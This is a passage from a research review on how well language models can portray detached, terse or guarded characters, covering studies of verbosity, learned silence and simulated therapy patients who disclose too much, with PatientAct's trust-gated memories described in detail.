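Training a model to be cold appears to have much the same result. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations with chat models, rewrote the replies in a "cold" style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral), and trained three models on them. The cold models answered factual and medical questions about as well as before, with error rates that ranged from 13 percentage points lower to 3 points higher. Training on warm versions of the replies raised the probability of an error by 7.4 points on average. A model can evidently become less warm and remain just as useful. That is good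 for an assistant, but it is of little help to someone who wants the model to play a parent who doesn't bother to explain fractions.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also tested two models that were told to be warm in the system prompt instead of being trained to be. The loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent than with training. This is only indirect evidence that a prompt changes a model less thoroughly than training does, because accuracy loss is a side effect of warmth, not a measure of the tone itself.

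*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, produced with activation steering, that range from warm and relationship-seeking to "cold, formal and relationship-avoiding". In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose in even steps from one version to the next. So steering can gradually reduce how much a model seeks a relationship, as well as change its tone. But the coldest version was also formal, which an uninvolved parent needn't be.

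### Companions who keep their distance

The best evidence that a chat model can act out detachment from an abstract description comes from the second half of Zhou and colleagues' study. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and DeepSeek V4 Pro a short description of each attachment style. The description of the dismissing style included "restricted emotionality", self-reliance and a tendency to play down close relationships, but no specific acts. For the conversations, they also told the model to show the pattern through its wording and choices without describing itself.

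Both models then described themselves as highly avoidant and not at all anxious. The researchers had them talk with other models as friends or romantic partners, with one side bringing up a problem and the other responding. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, scored the conversations without knowing which model was which. The table gives both judges' scores for the scenes in which a romantic partner comes to the model in distress, which are the closest to the failed maths test.

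| Model and persona | Avoidance in questionnaire (1–7) | Distance shown (1–5) | Emotional support given (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no persona | 2.4 | 1.5 and 1.0 | 4.2 and 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, dismissing | 6.3 | 3.2 and 2.4 | 2.7 and 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no persona | 2.5 | 1.4 and 1.0 | 4.3 and 4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, dismissing | 6.4 | 4.8 and 4.7 | 1.4 and 1.9 |

With the dismissing persona, DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced almost the same self-reports, but only DeepSeek's responses were thoroughly distant. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved about halfway toward that level of distance and still gave a fair amount of comfort. With the fearful persona, its self-reported avoidance was just as high (6.3), yet across all the scenes it was barely more distant than with no persona.

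DeepSeek's result is strong evidence against the idea that detachment is too abstract, or too much a matter of absence, for a chat model to act out. The prompt listed no behaviours, yet the model stopped doing what it normally does when someone is upset. After every message, each side also reported privately whether it wanted to go on talking. When DeepSeek responded with the dismissing persona, the first report of wanting to stop came after 2.7 messages on average, compared with 4.6 when it had no persona. That report may often have come from the partner.

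Human raters found the dismissing DeepSeek less distant than the LLM judges did. Four annotators read a sample of 32 of its conversations, covering all kinds of scene, and rated its distance at about 2.3 out of 5, compared with the judges' 3.4. The annotators did agree that it was the most distant of the six versions in the sample. Two students who chatted with eight versions also gave this one the lowest ratings.

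None of these scores separates detachment from hostility. The judges' definition of distance included defensiveness and changing the subject as well as detachment, and the other scales measured how good a companion the model was. A hostile partner who said "What did you expect? You're lazy" could have scored as badly on all of them as a detached one who said "Oh. Okay."

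## Limited communication: short replies and silence

The prompt for Ye and Gao's uninvolved parent also specified "a limited amount of communication". This sounds easier to act out than detachment because communication can be counted, but a reader could count words per reply, replies per conversation, conversations started, or information given.

A parent can limit the length of their messages, the information they share, how often they reply, or how often they start a conversation, without limiting the others. They can convey a great deal in five words, such as "Your grandmother died this morning", or talk about the traffic for ten minutes and convey almost nothing. A parent who answers every text with "ok" within seconds replies briefly but often. Another might never call, yet chat for an hour whenever the child does.

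Ye and Gao's set-up fixed two of the four quantities in advance, because every parent gave six replies and began none of the conversations, whatever its style. The uninvolved parent could limit communication only by using fewer words or giving away less. (The next section deals with withheld information.)

### What a short reply conveys

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained why saying too little can mean something. He argued that people in conversation expect some cooperation from each other, which he described in a set of maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. When a speaker obviously gives too little, the listener looks for a reason. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance.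 The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, though the teacher doesn't say so.

"Oh. Okay." works in a similar way. A child who tells a parent about a failed test can expect a question or some sympathy, and takes the lack of either as a lack of interest. The same reply to "I'm putting the bin out" would mean nothing in particular. The reply therefore conveys detachment by giving less than the child could expect, which a word count does not measure.

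Silence can also convey something, but not always what the description calls for. *HAMLET* (2025), a system for staging plays with AI actors, lets a character choose to say nothing. The reasons it lists include showing disapproval, asserting dominance and making someone uncomfortable. These would suit a hostile parent rather than an uninvolved one, who says nothing because nothing seems worth saying.

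### How much chat models say by default

By default, chat models tend to say more than is needed, which breaks the second part of Grice's maxim of quantity. In *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models* (2024), Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues gave personas to Vicuna, an open model, and had people chat with it in French. They named "extreme verbosity" as a major flaw of models trained to follow instructions.

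Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured the habit in 76 models. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a short answer, and for each one they worked out the shortest answer that would do. If that answer has *B* characters and the model's reply has *L*, the excess is

max(0, *L* − *B*)

so a model loses nothing for being even briefer. Some of the prompts were simple factual questions and some asked for a single line of code. The rest were unclear or nearly empty messages, including "ok", "cool" and "thanks", where "You're welcome" is plenty.

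GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy model overall. On unclear or nearly empty messages, which children often send their parents, its median excess was 18 characters, compared with 190 (around thirty words) for GPT-5.2. But Borisov and colleagues used no system prompt, so their figures describe default assistant behavior and don't show how far a persona could change it.

### Speaking less on request

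A persona can change how much a language model says, at least somewhat. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to produce the speech, gestures and tone of voice of an animated man, who was either introverted or extraverted. He talked with a second agent that had no assigned personality. In one scenario he answered three ice-breaking questions, and in the other he was a buyer in a dispute over a refund. The researchers ran each scenario ten times.

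| Scenario | Extravert, words per reply | Introvert, words per reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-breaking | 90.6 | 56.3 | −38% |
| Dispute | 56.3 | 41.5 | −26% |

The introvert gave shorter replies than the extravert, as expected, but still used 56 words to answer an ice-breaker, which many people would find chatty. Most of the difference came from shorter sentences, since the introvert used almost as many of them as the extravert (4.9 compared with 5.8). The researchers did not report the length of replies without an assigned personality, so the difference could come partly from the extravert talking more than usual.

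Thirty people then watched videos of the agents and rated the extravert as clearly more extraverted than the introvert. When they picked the verbal cues that had influenced them, length made up only 14% of their choices for the introvert and 9% for the extravert, while manner of speaking made up just over half for both. Viewers may not notice what influences them, but this suggests that cutting a reply to eight words would not be enough to make a character seem reserved.

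Current models can get close when a prompt asks for an exact length, such as eight words. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the instruction "Answer using exactly N words", eleven of the models gave the correct length 49.5% of the time on average. The typical error was 0.71 words, counting correct answers as zero. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six models succeeded 89.4% of the time. The main results exclude two Gemini models because their saved answers were only about three words long whatever the target, possibly due to a software fault.

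The wording of the limit mattered a good deal. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", the success rate fell to 28.9% and the average error rose to about three words. In a further test of nine models, a positive sentence with the number at the end did almost as badly, so the prohibition alone doesn't explain the drop. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 83% of the time with "avoid" but only 36% with the positive sentence. People who read the original instructions nearly always understood them as the same request.

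Older models could also follow length limits for longer texts. *BeLLMan* (2025) describes a test with summaries of 100 to 1,000 words. Larger models generally kept closer to the requested length, and GPT-4o came closest.

So the vagueness of "limited" probably causes more trouble than any inability to be brief. A writer can replace the word with a number. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) capped each message at 150 characters after people in a pilot found their AI discussion partners tiring to read. However, Zhan and colleagues used no personas, and answering a quiz question in eight words is easier than answering a miserable child in eight. A fixed limit is also crude, since the uninvolved parent may need more than eight words to explain how to stop a cut from bleeding.

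Limiting the number of words in a reply also does little to limit its information. "Jupiter" is one word, but it fully answers the question about the largest planet.

### When the model has to say something

An ordinary chat program has the model reply to every message, so the model can't stay silent the way a parent can look up from a phone and say nothing. The model has to write the silence as text, such as "(doesn't look up)", or the surrounding software has to supply it.

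Some software prevents silence. In one of their tasks, Njifenjou and colleagues had Vicuna discuss a picture with a partner, and a filter checked each reply before sending it. The filter treated empty replies, which occurred in 8% of turns, as errors. It then reran the request with an added instruction to write a sentence of a few words, and this worked every time. The filter also caught replies that were too long, in 15% of turns, and added an instruction to use one sentence, but this fixed only about a quarter of them. At least for this small and now old model, empty replies were much easier to fix than long ones.

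Other designers have given their systems a way to stay quiet. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), on AI players of the party game Werewolf, mentions one system in which the players bid for the chance to speak, and another in which one component decides whether to speak and a second writes the words. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to decide when to respond and when to stay quiet in group chats, a feature it began to withdraw in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, the aim was to simplify the product, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT kept quiet.

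The same interface also prevents an ordinary chat model from beginning a conversation, so a model playing the uninvolved parent waits to be addressed, just as one playing a devoted parent does. Speech models that listen and talk continuously can start talking on their own. In an example from *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026), several versions of one speech model answered a question and then heard 100 seconds of silence. One version with further training started talking again nine times, while the original model and two versions trained in other ways stayed quiet.

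### Teaching a model when to stay silent

Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can choose silence when the software allows it in *When2Speak*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16,000 group conversations between two to six people and an AI assistant, based on questions from Yahoo Answers. The assistant was meant to speak only one to three times in each conversation. The tested models saw the last eight messages and chose between two symbols, one for speaking and one for silence. Their instructions were to contribute when they had something valuable to add, but also to "exercise restraint".

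The researchers measured two error rates. The false interruption rate is the share of turns calling for silence in which the model spoke, and the missed intervention rate is the share of turns calling for speech in which it stayed silent. The table shows both rates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at three stages.

| Stage | False interruptions | Missed interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 73.1% | 12.8% |
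| After training on example decisions | 4.4% | 52.1% |
| After further training by reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% |

With instructions alone, the model spoke on nearly three quarters of the turns where it should have stayed silent. Training on examples almost eliminated these interruptions, but the model then missed more than half of the turns it should have taken. Results were similar for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. Training reduced its false interruption rate from 74.9% to 5.0%, but it then missed 48.8% of the turns it should have taken.

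The examples probably explain the swing. Silence was correct in about seven turns out of eight, so a model that always chose it would usually be right. Two very small models did this after training. For the reinforcement learning stage, Nama and colleagues used equal numbers of speaking and silent turns, because otherwise Llama soon stopped speaking altogether. They rewarded correct decisions and penalized interruptions. This led to far fewer missed turns but about five times as many interruptions as before.

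Initially, GPT-4o mini interrupted in 25.7% of the silent turns, while Qwen3 8B, given the same instructions, never spoke at all. "Exercise restraint" is an abstract description much like "limited communication", and the two models responded to it in almost opposite ways.

The study is only indirect evidence about characters. GPT-4 Turbo decided which turns called for speech by judging when a helpful assistant would be useful. A model playing an uninvolved parent should stay silent in many of those turns. In 86% of them, nobody had addressed the assistant by name, and ignoring a general question at the dinner table would be in character for such a parent. But the trained models kept quiet because silence was usually the safe choice in their training examples, and that wouldn't help a model playing the parent tell a question about homework from a call for help.

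### Compared with recorded people

In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) judged speech models against real people. They took 176 recordings of lively, casual two-person conversations and put a model in the place of one speaker. At 300 points, the other speaker had paused and then continued, and the real listener had said nothing. At another 300, the speaker had finished and the listener had replied. In the table, 1.0 would mean the model's typical reply was as long as the person's.

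| System | Stayed silent at pauses | Speaking time, relative to person | Words, relative to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice | 0% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT Realtime, default setting | 2% | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Moshi | 39% | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 7.8 | 3.9 |

Bastani and Modarressi's claim that no system said as little as the person did holds for speaking time but not for word count, since Moshi typically used fewer words than the person. The speaking times for Moshi and PersonaPlex are doubtful because the researchers later found faults in how their software recorded when these two stopped talking. The times for the other three systems are more reliable, and Grok's was quite close to the person's.

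The lack of silence in the first three systems came mostly from their turn detectors, not their models. Each detector requests a reply when the user stops speaking, so it treated the pause as the end of a turn. The researchers also tried GPT Realtime with a detector that waits longer and takes into account what the user has said. With this detector, the model produced no words at 5% of the pauses, and mostly it just spoke later, after the user had resumed.

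Moshi and PersonaPlex have no such detector and can stay silent on their own, though their silence isn't necessarily restraint. Moshi also produced no words at 19% of the points where the person had replied. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that in replays of 40 long recorded conversations, Moshi went at least two minutes with hardly a word every time. A user might mistake this malfunction for a convincing portrayal of an uninvolved parent.

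These systems received a short description of who they were and how they knew the other person, but no instruction to be brief, so the benchmark measures how much they talk by default.

### Whether training rewards long answers

A common explanation for this wordiness is that developers train chat models on people's preferences, and people, or the reward models that stand in for them, prefer longer answers. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that chat models gained from human feedback. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and LLM judges, when given pairs of answers, chose the wordier one 60.1% of the time. It traced such preferences to an imbalance in the training data between the answers people chose and those they rejected.

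Whether people prefer shorter replies is less clear. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), AI models facilitated small-group discussions about how to divide money between charities. The groups liked Claude Haiku least, though it was less wordy than the Gemini and GPT models. The models differed in other ways too, so the groups may have disliked something else about Haiku. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred short answers for simple questions.

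More recent reward models don't all favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, padded or not. The oldest model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded, so it was evidently rewarding length. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes chose the shorter wrong answer instead. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

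This weakens the explanation for current models, though not decisively. Maths solutions are a special case, and the five reward models are public, so they may differ from those that large companies use for their products. Borisov and colleagues attribute the wordiness they measured to this stage of training, but they did not compare any model before and after it. They found only a slight tendency for newer models to be wordier (a correlation of 0.21 with release date). Their least wordy model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had also been trained on human feedback, so such training doesn't have to produce long answers. Vicuna may have learned to give long answers by imitation, without any reward for length, because its developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT.

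A preference for long answers also cannot explain why a model answers at all when silence would be better. Nama and colleagues point instead to the practice of training a model to give the best possible response to each prompt, which assumes that a response is always wanted. A model could learn from this to be brief, but would have few chances to learn to say nothing.

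## Withholding: simulated patients who tell too much

Unlike the uninvolved parent, a guarded person has something to say but keeps it back. Guarded people disclose little, where disclosure means giving someone personal information that one could have withheld.

Researchers have studied this mostly in clinical training, where students practise interviews on simulated patients, traditionally played by actors and now sometimes by chat models. Drawing out information is a large part of what students have to learn. In *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) had 148 medical students interview patients with depression played by GPT-4. Despite explicit instructions, most students asked too little about suicide or nothing at all. A patient who mentioned suicide without being asked would have hidden that mistake.

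A guarded patient is harder to play than a quiet one. The model needs access to the fact being withheld, or its other answers may be inconsistent with it. It has to withhold the fact while the student is asking about it, then reveal it later for a good reason, such as a direct question or a sign that the student can be trusted. Students learn as little from a patient who never opens up as from one who explains everything in the first reply.

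### Reluctance, refusal, ignorance and resistance

Suppose a counsellor asks a man with a drinking problem how much he drank last week. If he is reluctant, he might say, "A bit. It was a rough week." He knows the answer but would rather not give it, and a tactful follow-up might get it out of him. If he refuses, he says so openly: "I'm not going into that." If he doesn't know, he might say, "No idea, I wasn't counting," and he couldn't give a better answer even if he trusted the counsellor more.

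Resistance is broader, because it is directed at the therapy and needn't involve a secret. A resistant patient can talk a great deal. The man might complain that everyone asks about his drinking and nobody asks about his back, or he might agree with everything the counsellor suggests without meaning it.

One reply is often not enough to tell these apart, and a simulator can easily produce one in place of another. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, Ismail, Azman and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write practice dialogues in English and Malay. When the doctor asked about something missing from the patient's profile, the model was supposed to reply with a question such as "Why do you ask?" instead of inventing a fact. A student would reasonably conclude from this reply that the patient is hiding the answer, when the profile doesn't contain one.

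*PatientSim*, a simulator of emergency patients by Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), distinguishes refusing to answer from not knowing the answer. Its "distrustful" patients refuse questions that seem unnecessary, while patients with low recall forget earlier diagnoses and current medicines. But the model also has to withhold the hospital's diagnosis, which the patient wouldn't know. The prompt includes the diagnosis to indicate how ill the patient is, along with an instruction not to reveal it.

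### Patients who cooperate too much

Counsellors noticed that simulated patients told them too much in SimPatient, a training system described in *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025). GPT-4o played patients who misused alcohol. After every message from the counsellor, the system updated four scores from 1 to 10, including the patient's confidence in resisting alcohol and awareness of having a problem. Eighteen professional and student counsellors each had three ten-minute sessions with one patient.

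The counsellors generally found the patients lifelike, but several wanted more resistance and more mixed feelings about giving up alcohol. One asked for "some really hardcore resistance", and another observed that real patients relapse more often. A student found some responses "machine-like", particularly when the patient wasn't assertive or failed to lie convincingly about what had happened between sessions. Participants identified the patient's assigned personality type no better than chance, although they usually got the gender and occupation right.

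SimPatient had no setting for resistance, though some of the counsellors asked for one, so these comments don't show that GPT-4o was unable to play a resistant patient. Ismail and colleagues, by contrast, told GPT-5 to limit each reply to what the doctor's question called for and not to disclose everything at once. Medical specialists reviewed about 59,000 of the resulting exchanges and gave the patients' replies an average of 4.58 out of 5, but their recurring criticisms included over-explanation. Their comments also covered the simulated doctors, who may have done some of the over-explaining.

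Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) counted cases of excessive disclosure more directly in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*. Two psychology experts interviewed GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, as it played 30 psychiatric patients. The model was given the patients' case records and a plain instruction to act the part. The experts flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of the 30 interviews, so newer models evidently still have the problem in some conversations.

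Designers of later simulators start from the same complaint. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) names oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the two most common problems with simulated patients. According to *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026), simulated therapy clients reveal too much too early, accept the therapist's interpretations without resistance and resolve their main problem within a single session.

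There are two main explanations for why simulated patients tell too much, and both could be true. Steenstra and colleagues point to training on human feedback, which makes models agreeable and compliant. Sabour and colleagues blame the design of the simulators, which usually put the whole profile in the prompt, so the model can mention a childhood humiliation as easily as a bad night's sleep. A secret in the prompt is much like the forbidden words in Rana's experiment, because the trainee's question makes it the obvious thing to say.

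### Telling the model to hold back

The easiest remedy is to add rules to the prompt. In *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025) turned each of 12 personality traits into instructions about behaviour. A "stoic" patient, for example, plays down symptoms. The prompt also divides symptoms into primary and secondary, includes the order "NEVER reveal all symptoms at once", and delays the secondary symptoms until several turns have passed.

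That last rule makes the patient less forthcoming, but it releases information as time passes, regardless of what the student does. A rude student who keeps typing would apparently learn of the same symptoms as a considerate one. Four physicians tried the simulator with three models and mostly gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 for general realism. GPT-4 got its lowest average, 3.0, for showing realistic uncertainty and memory lapses. Nobody tested whether the stoic patients were stoic. Each model played only one case, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is better.

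PatientSim provides some indirect evidence about playing down symptoms. It instructs its "overly positive" patients to under-report symptoms and stay cheerful. A doctor played by GPT-4o mini included the correct diagnosis among its suggestions for 38% of these patients, compared with 71% of patients with a neutral personality. For human clinicians, the figures were 69% and 83%. With about 18 patients of each kind, the clinicians' difference is only two or three patients, but the simulated doctor's larger drop suggests that the patients did withhold useful information from it.

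Holderried and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to show reluctance on sensitive subjects and gave it example dialogues to imitate. Experts checked 778 of its answers from conversations in which students had misjudged the patient's condition. GPT-4 stayed in role in 725 (93%). To count, an answer had to respond to the question and agree with the patient's script. An answer could do both and still tell the student far too much, so the figure doesn't measure reluctance.

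PatientSim describes its characters in the most detail. It has 37 personas: 36 combine one of six personalities with one of three levels of English and one of two levels of recall, and the last is a highly confused patient. The distrustful personality consists of four concrete instructions: doubt the doctor's knowledge, question the doctor's intentions, refuse questions that seem unnecessary, and contradict the doctor by citing friends or online sources. Four clinicians interviewed 108 patients with these personas, played by Llama 3.3 70B, and rated their quality 3.89 out of 4 on average.

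Models varied widely in how well they followed the same instructions. An LLM judge gave all eight models a perfect 4.00 for the neutral personality. For the distrustful one, three models scored 4.00, GPT-4o mini scored 2.76, and Qwen2.5 72B scored 1.71. Kyung and colleagues suspect that safety training makes some models avoid negative emotions.

A high score for distrust also doesn't mean that the patient gave little away. Expressing suspicion takes words, and distrustful patients in the clinicians' interviews used about 36 per reply, compared with about 20 for neutral patients. The clinicians knew which persona they were rating and were asked whether the personality came across, so a patient who grumbled about the doctor and then answered everything could have scored well.

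### How PatientAct controls disclosure

Sabour and colleagues took more of the decision out of the prompt. PatientAct begins with a detailed profile of the client, including what made the person vulnerable, what set off the current trouble and what keeps it going. Basic information, such as age, occupation and the reason for seeking help, is always available to the model. GPT-5.4 divides most of the rest into separate memories and gives each one three labels:

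- the trust the client must have in the therapist before sharing it, from 1.0 (active refusal to engage) to 4.0 (full openness)
- the topics that make it relevant
- whether the client becomes visibly uncomfortable when the therapist gets close to it too soon.

GPT-5.4 follows written guidance to label facts that other people can observe, such as missed work, as easy to share and anything involving shame or painful relationships as hard to share. Sabour and colleagues based the trust scale on earlier research that identified seven levels of trust in 212 real counselling sessions.

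The client starts each session with a trust level of 2.5. When the therapist speaks, the software looks for memories on the same topic and makes each one available if the client's trust has reached its threshold. If a memory's threshold is still too high and it has the discomfort label, the software flags that the therapist is approaching a sensitive area.

The language model then picks one of seven emotional reactions, such as "understood", "challenged" or "scared", and rates it as low, moderate or high. Next it picks one of eight behaviours, such as recounting events, exploring emotions or resisting. The prompt for this step includes general guidance, for example that resistance is likely near a sensitive area and that a client who has opened up several times in a row naturally pulls back.

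If the model picks resistance, it must also choose one of seven forms. Resistance can affect how much the patient says (very brief answers), what they say (changing the subject) or how they say it (becoming defensive). The forms also include hostility, retreating into analysis, and agreeing without real engagement. Because hostility is only one of the seven, the design can separate qualities that raters tended to mix up when judging the rationalizer, the detached patient described earlier.

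The model writes the client's reply only after these choices are made. It receives the reaction, the behaviour and the available memories, but not the text of memories that are still unavailable. The client's trust is then updated in a separate step, based on how the exchange affected it. Trust can stay the same, or it can rise or fall slightly (by 0.25) or significantly (by 0.5).

### One turn with numbers

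Sabour and colleagues print the profile of Sofia Ramirez, a student who works part-time in food service. The memories below come from that profile, but the thresholds, the conversation and the model's choices are invented to show how the rules work. The therapist says, "You haven't been sleeping. Have you been able to tell anyone how bad it is?" These words relate to three memories.

| Memory | Trust needed | Causes discomfort | Status at trust 2.5 |
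|---|---|---|---|
| She sleeps badly most nights | 2.0 | No | Available |
| She believes people pull away if she needs too much | 3.0 | No | Withheld |
| At 13, she said she was overwhelmed and a caregiver called her dramatic | 4.0 | Yes | Withheld, and marked as a sensitive area |

The model picks "scared" at moderate intensity, then chooses to resist by staying on the surface. It writes, "Not really. I'm just up till three most nights, it's annoying." The reply uses the one available memory and avoids the rest of the question. Sofia's trust stays at 2.5 because the therapist asked something reasonable.

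If the therapist answers, "We can leave that for now," this respect for her reluctance might raise her trust to 2.75. Another slight gain would bring it to 3.0 and make the belief about people pulling away available. The memory from age 13 requires a trust level of 4.0, which is 1.5 above the starting point, so reaching it would take six slight gains or three significant ones, without any losses. If the therapist pushes for an answer instead, her trust would fall to 2.0, a significant loss. One more loss would make even her poor sleep unavailable.

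The therapist's behaviour therefore determines what the client reveals. This is the main advance over a rule that waits for several turns to pass.

### What the raters found

Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with three earlier simulators in 40 clinical situations, half involving depression and half anxiety. Patient-ψ puts a profile of the client's beliefs and coping strategies in the prompt. AnnaAgent uses a simpler profile but changes the client's emotions during the conversation. ConsistentMI tracks how receptive the client is and selects actions to match. GPT-4o played the clients in every system, and each client talked to the same simulated therapist for 15 turns.

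Raters with a background in psychology scored 80 of the 160 conversations without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-5.4 scored all 160. The table shows two of the five scales, which run from 1 to 5. Its last three rows show PatientAct with one part removed.

| System | Disclosure pacing, people | Disclosure pacing, LLM judge | Resistance quality, people | Resistance quality, LLM judge |
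|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-ψ | 3.65 | 4.60 | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.50 | 4.05 | 3.08 | 2.92 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.05 | 3.33 | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| **PatientAct** | **4.15** | **4.42** | **3.82** | **3.25** |
| No trust thresholds | 3.22 | 4.33 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 3.40 | 4.38 | 2.78 | 2.67 |
| No reaction or behaviour steps | 3.75 | 4.75 | 2.98 | 3.45 |

Human raters rated PatientAct highest on all five scales. It beat the best earlier system by 0.67 points on resistance quality and by 0.50 on disclosure pacing. In one example, all four systems played an older woman who had been criticised at work and was in conflict with her partner. By the fourth turn, Patient-ψ's client was explaining that she second-guessed everything she said for fear of upsetting her partner, while PatientAct's client asked whether they could talk about something else.

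The LLM judge ranked the systems differently, preferring Patient-ψ for coherence and disclosure pacing and ConsistentMI for resistance. It also scored PatientAct higher on all five scales when the reaction and behaviour steps were removed, while people scored it lower. A developer who relied on this judge would have removed steps that raised the human scores. Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may favour text close to the default style of the related GPT-4o, and that ConsistentMI's more structured resistance is easier for a model to recognise.

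They also conclude that a good profile matters more than mechanisms that adjust the client's behaviour, because Patient-ψ came second on most scales with a fixed profile. Their own human ratings suggest otherwise, since a reduced version of PatientAct with its whole profile in the prompt scored below Patient-ψ on all five scales. A richer profile may just give the client more to reveal when nothing restrains it.

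The simulated therapist's prompt told it to respect resistance and not to press for insight. This suited PatientAct, where respecting resistance is one of the things that raises the client's trust. The comparison therefore tested the clients only with a considerate therapist, and we don't know whether they would have closed up with a pushy one, which a trainee would also need to experience.

### Hiding the facts from the model

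Mohta and colleagues use a similar method in a system for training psychiatrists, which they described in November 2026. Each hidden fact has a trust threshold and an opening condition, which depends on the clinician's behaviour and the situation. The model that writes the patient's replies doesn't receive the fact until both are met. The software also removes the fact from the material used to update the patient's memory of the consultation, since the model could otherwise learn it from there.

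In this system, Mohta and colleagues also take the choice of the patient's behaviour away from the language model, which only puts that behaviour into words. A separate learning algorithm picks one of seven feelings, four attitudes to the clinician, eight kinds of reply and three levels of strength, which makes 672 combinations. The algorithm learns from scores for earlier replies. The system is unfinished and they report no results, so it shows where designers are heading but not whether the approach works.

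Hiding a fact from the model makes it nearly impossible for the model to blurt it out, but also prevents it from doing some of what a guarded person can do. Someone who relapsed on Saturday can hint at it, steer around it or lie about it, as SimPatient's counsellors wanted. A model that hasn't received the fact can't lie about it. If the trainee asks, the model may invent a sober weekend, which the patient will have to take back once the model receives the fact. The trainee might think the patient has finally admitted a lie, or that the computer has made a mistake.

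### Whether the model or the software is guarded

PatientAct's client doesn't tell the therapist about a childhood memory partly because the software hasn't yet given that memory to the model. An actor playing a guarded patient would know the whole case and hold some of it back, but PatientAct gives the model the case in stages. This makes no difference to a trainee who gets a realistic interview, but it matters when judging whether a model can turn the word "guarded" into guarded behaviour.

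Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that GPT-4o needed those parts. When Sabour and colleagues put the whole profile in the prompt, human ratings fell by 1.04 points for resistance quality and 0.75 for disclosure pacing. Hiding facts was not enough, because resistance quality still fell by 0.84 when they kept the thresholds but removed the reaction and behaviour steps. Keeping a fact from a model prevents it from revealing that fact, but doesn't necessarily make it deflect questions as someone with a secret would.

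Language models also contributed to PatientAct's success. One decided how much trust each memory required, and another judged whether the therapist had earned it. A model also chose when and how to resist, though with guidance. Models can apparently make each of these judgements well enough when the software prompts them for one at a time. PatientAct's success doesn't show that a model could make them all by itself during a conversation if it were told only that the patient is "guarded".

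The best evidence that a model can withhold information in its prompt comes from Mohammadi and colleagues. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra on the same 30 cases with both plain role-play and more structured profiles. The structured profiles put all the facts in the prompt and labelled each one as something the patient could volunteer, should mention only once the topic came up, should reveal only when asked directly, or should at first withhold. With these profiles, the experts flagged excessive disclosure in 3 interviews, compared with 11 for plain role-play, and their average authenticity rating rose from 3.47 to 4.50 out of 5.

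So a recent model can usually hold back facts it has been given. The new profiles also added a life story, personality traits and other guidance, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of these additions. The labels also specified in advance which facts the patient should guard, much as a list of detached acts specifies what a detached parent does. The plain version had no such labels, yet the experts saw no excessive disclosure in 19 of the 30 interviews.

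None of these studies runs the most direct test, which would give one recent model the same secrets under three conditions: with only the word "guarded", with a label on each fact, and with each fact hidden until the trainee has earned it. Researchers could then count how often the model revealed a secret too early and how often it never revealed it.

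## Consistency across situations and long conversations

A model playing a guarded patient can open up once the therapist has earned some trust and still be in character, just as a reserved person may talk freely to an old friend. But if the patient opens up only because the conversation has gone on for a while, the model has fallen out of character. Knowing how much a trait normally varies helps distinguish the two cases.

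### A trait as a spread of moments

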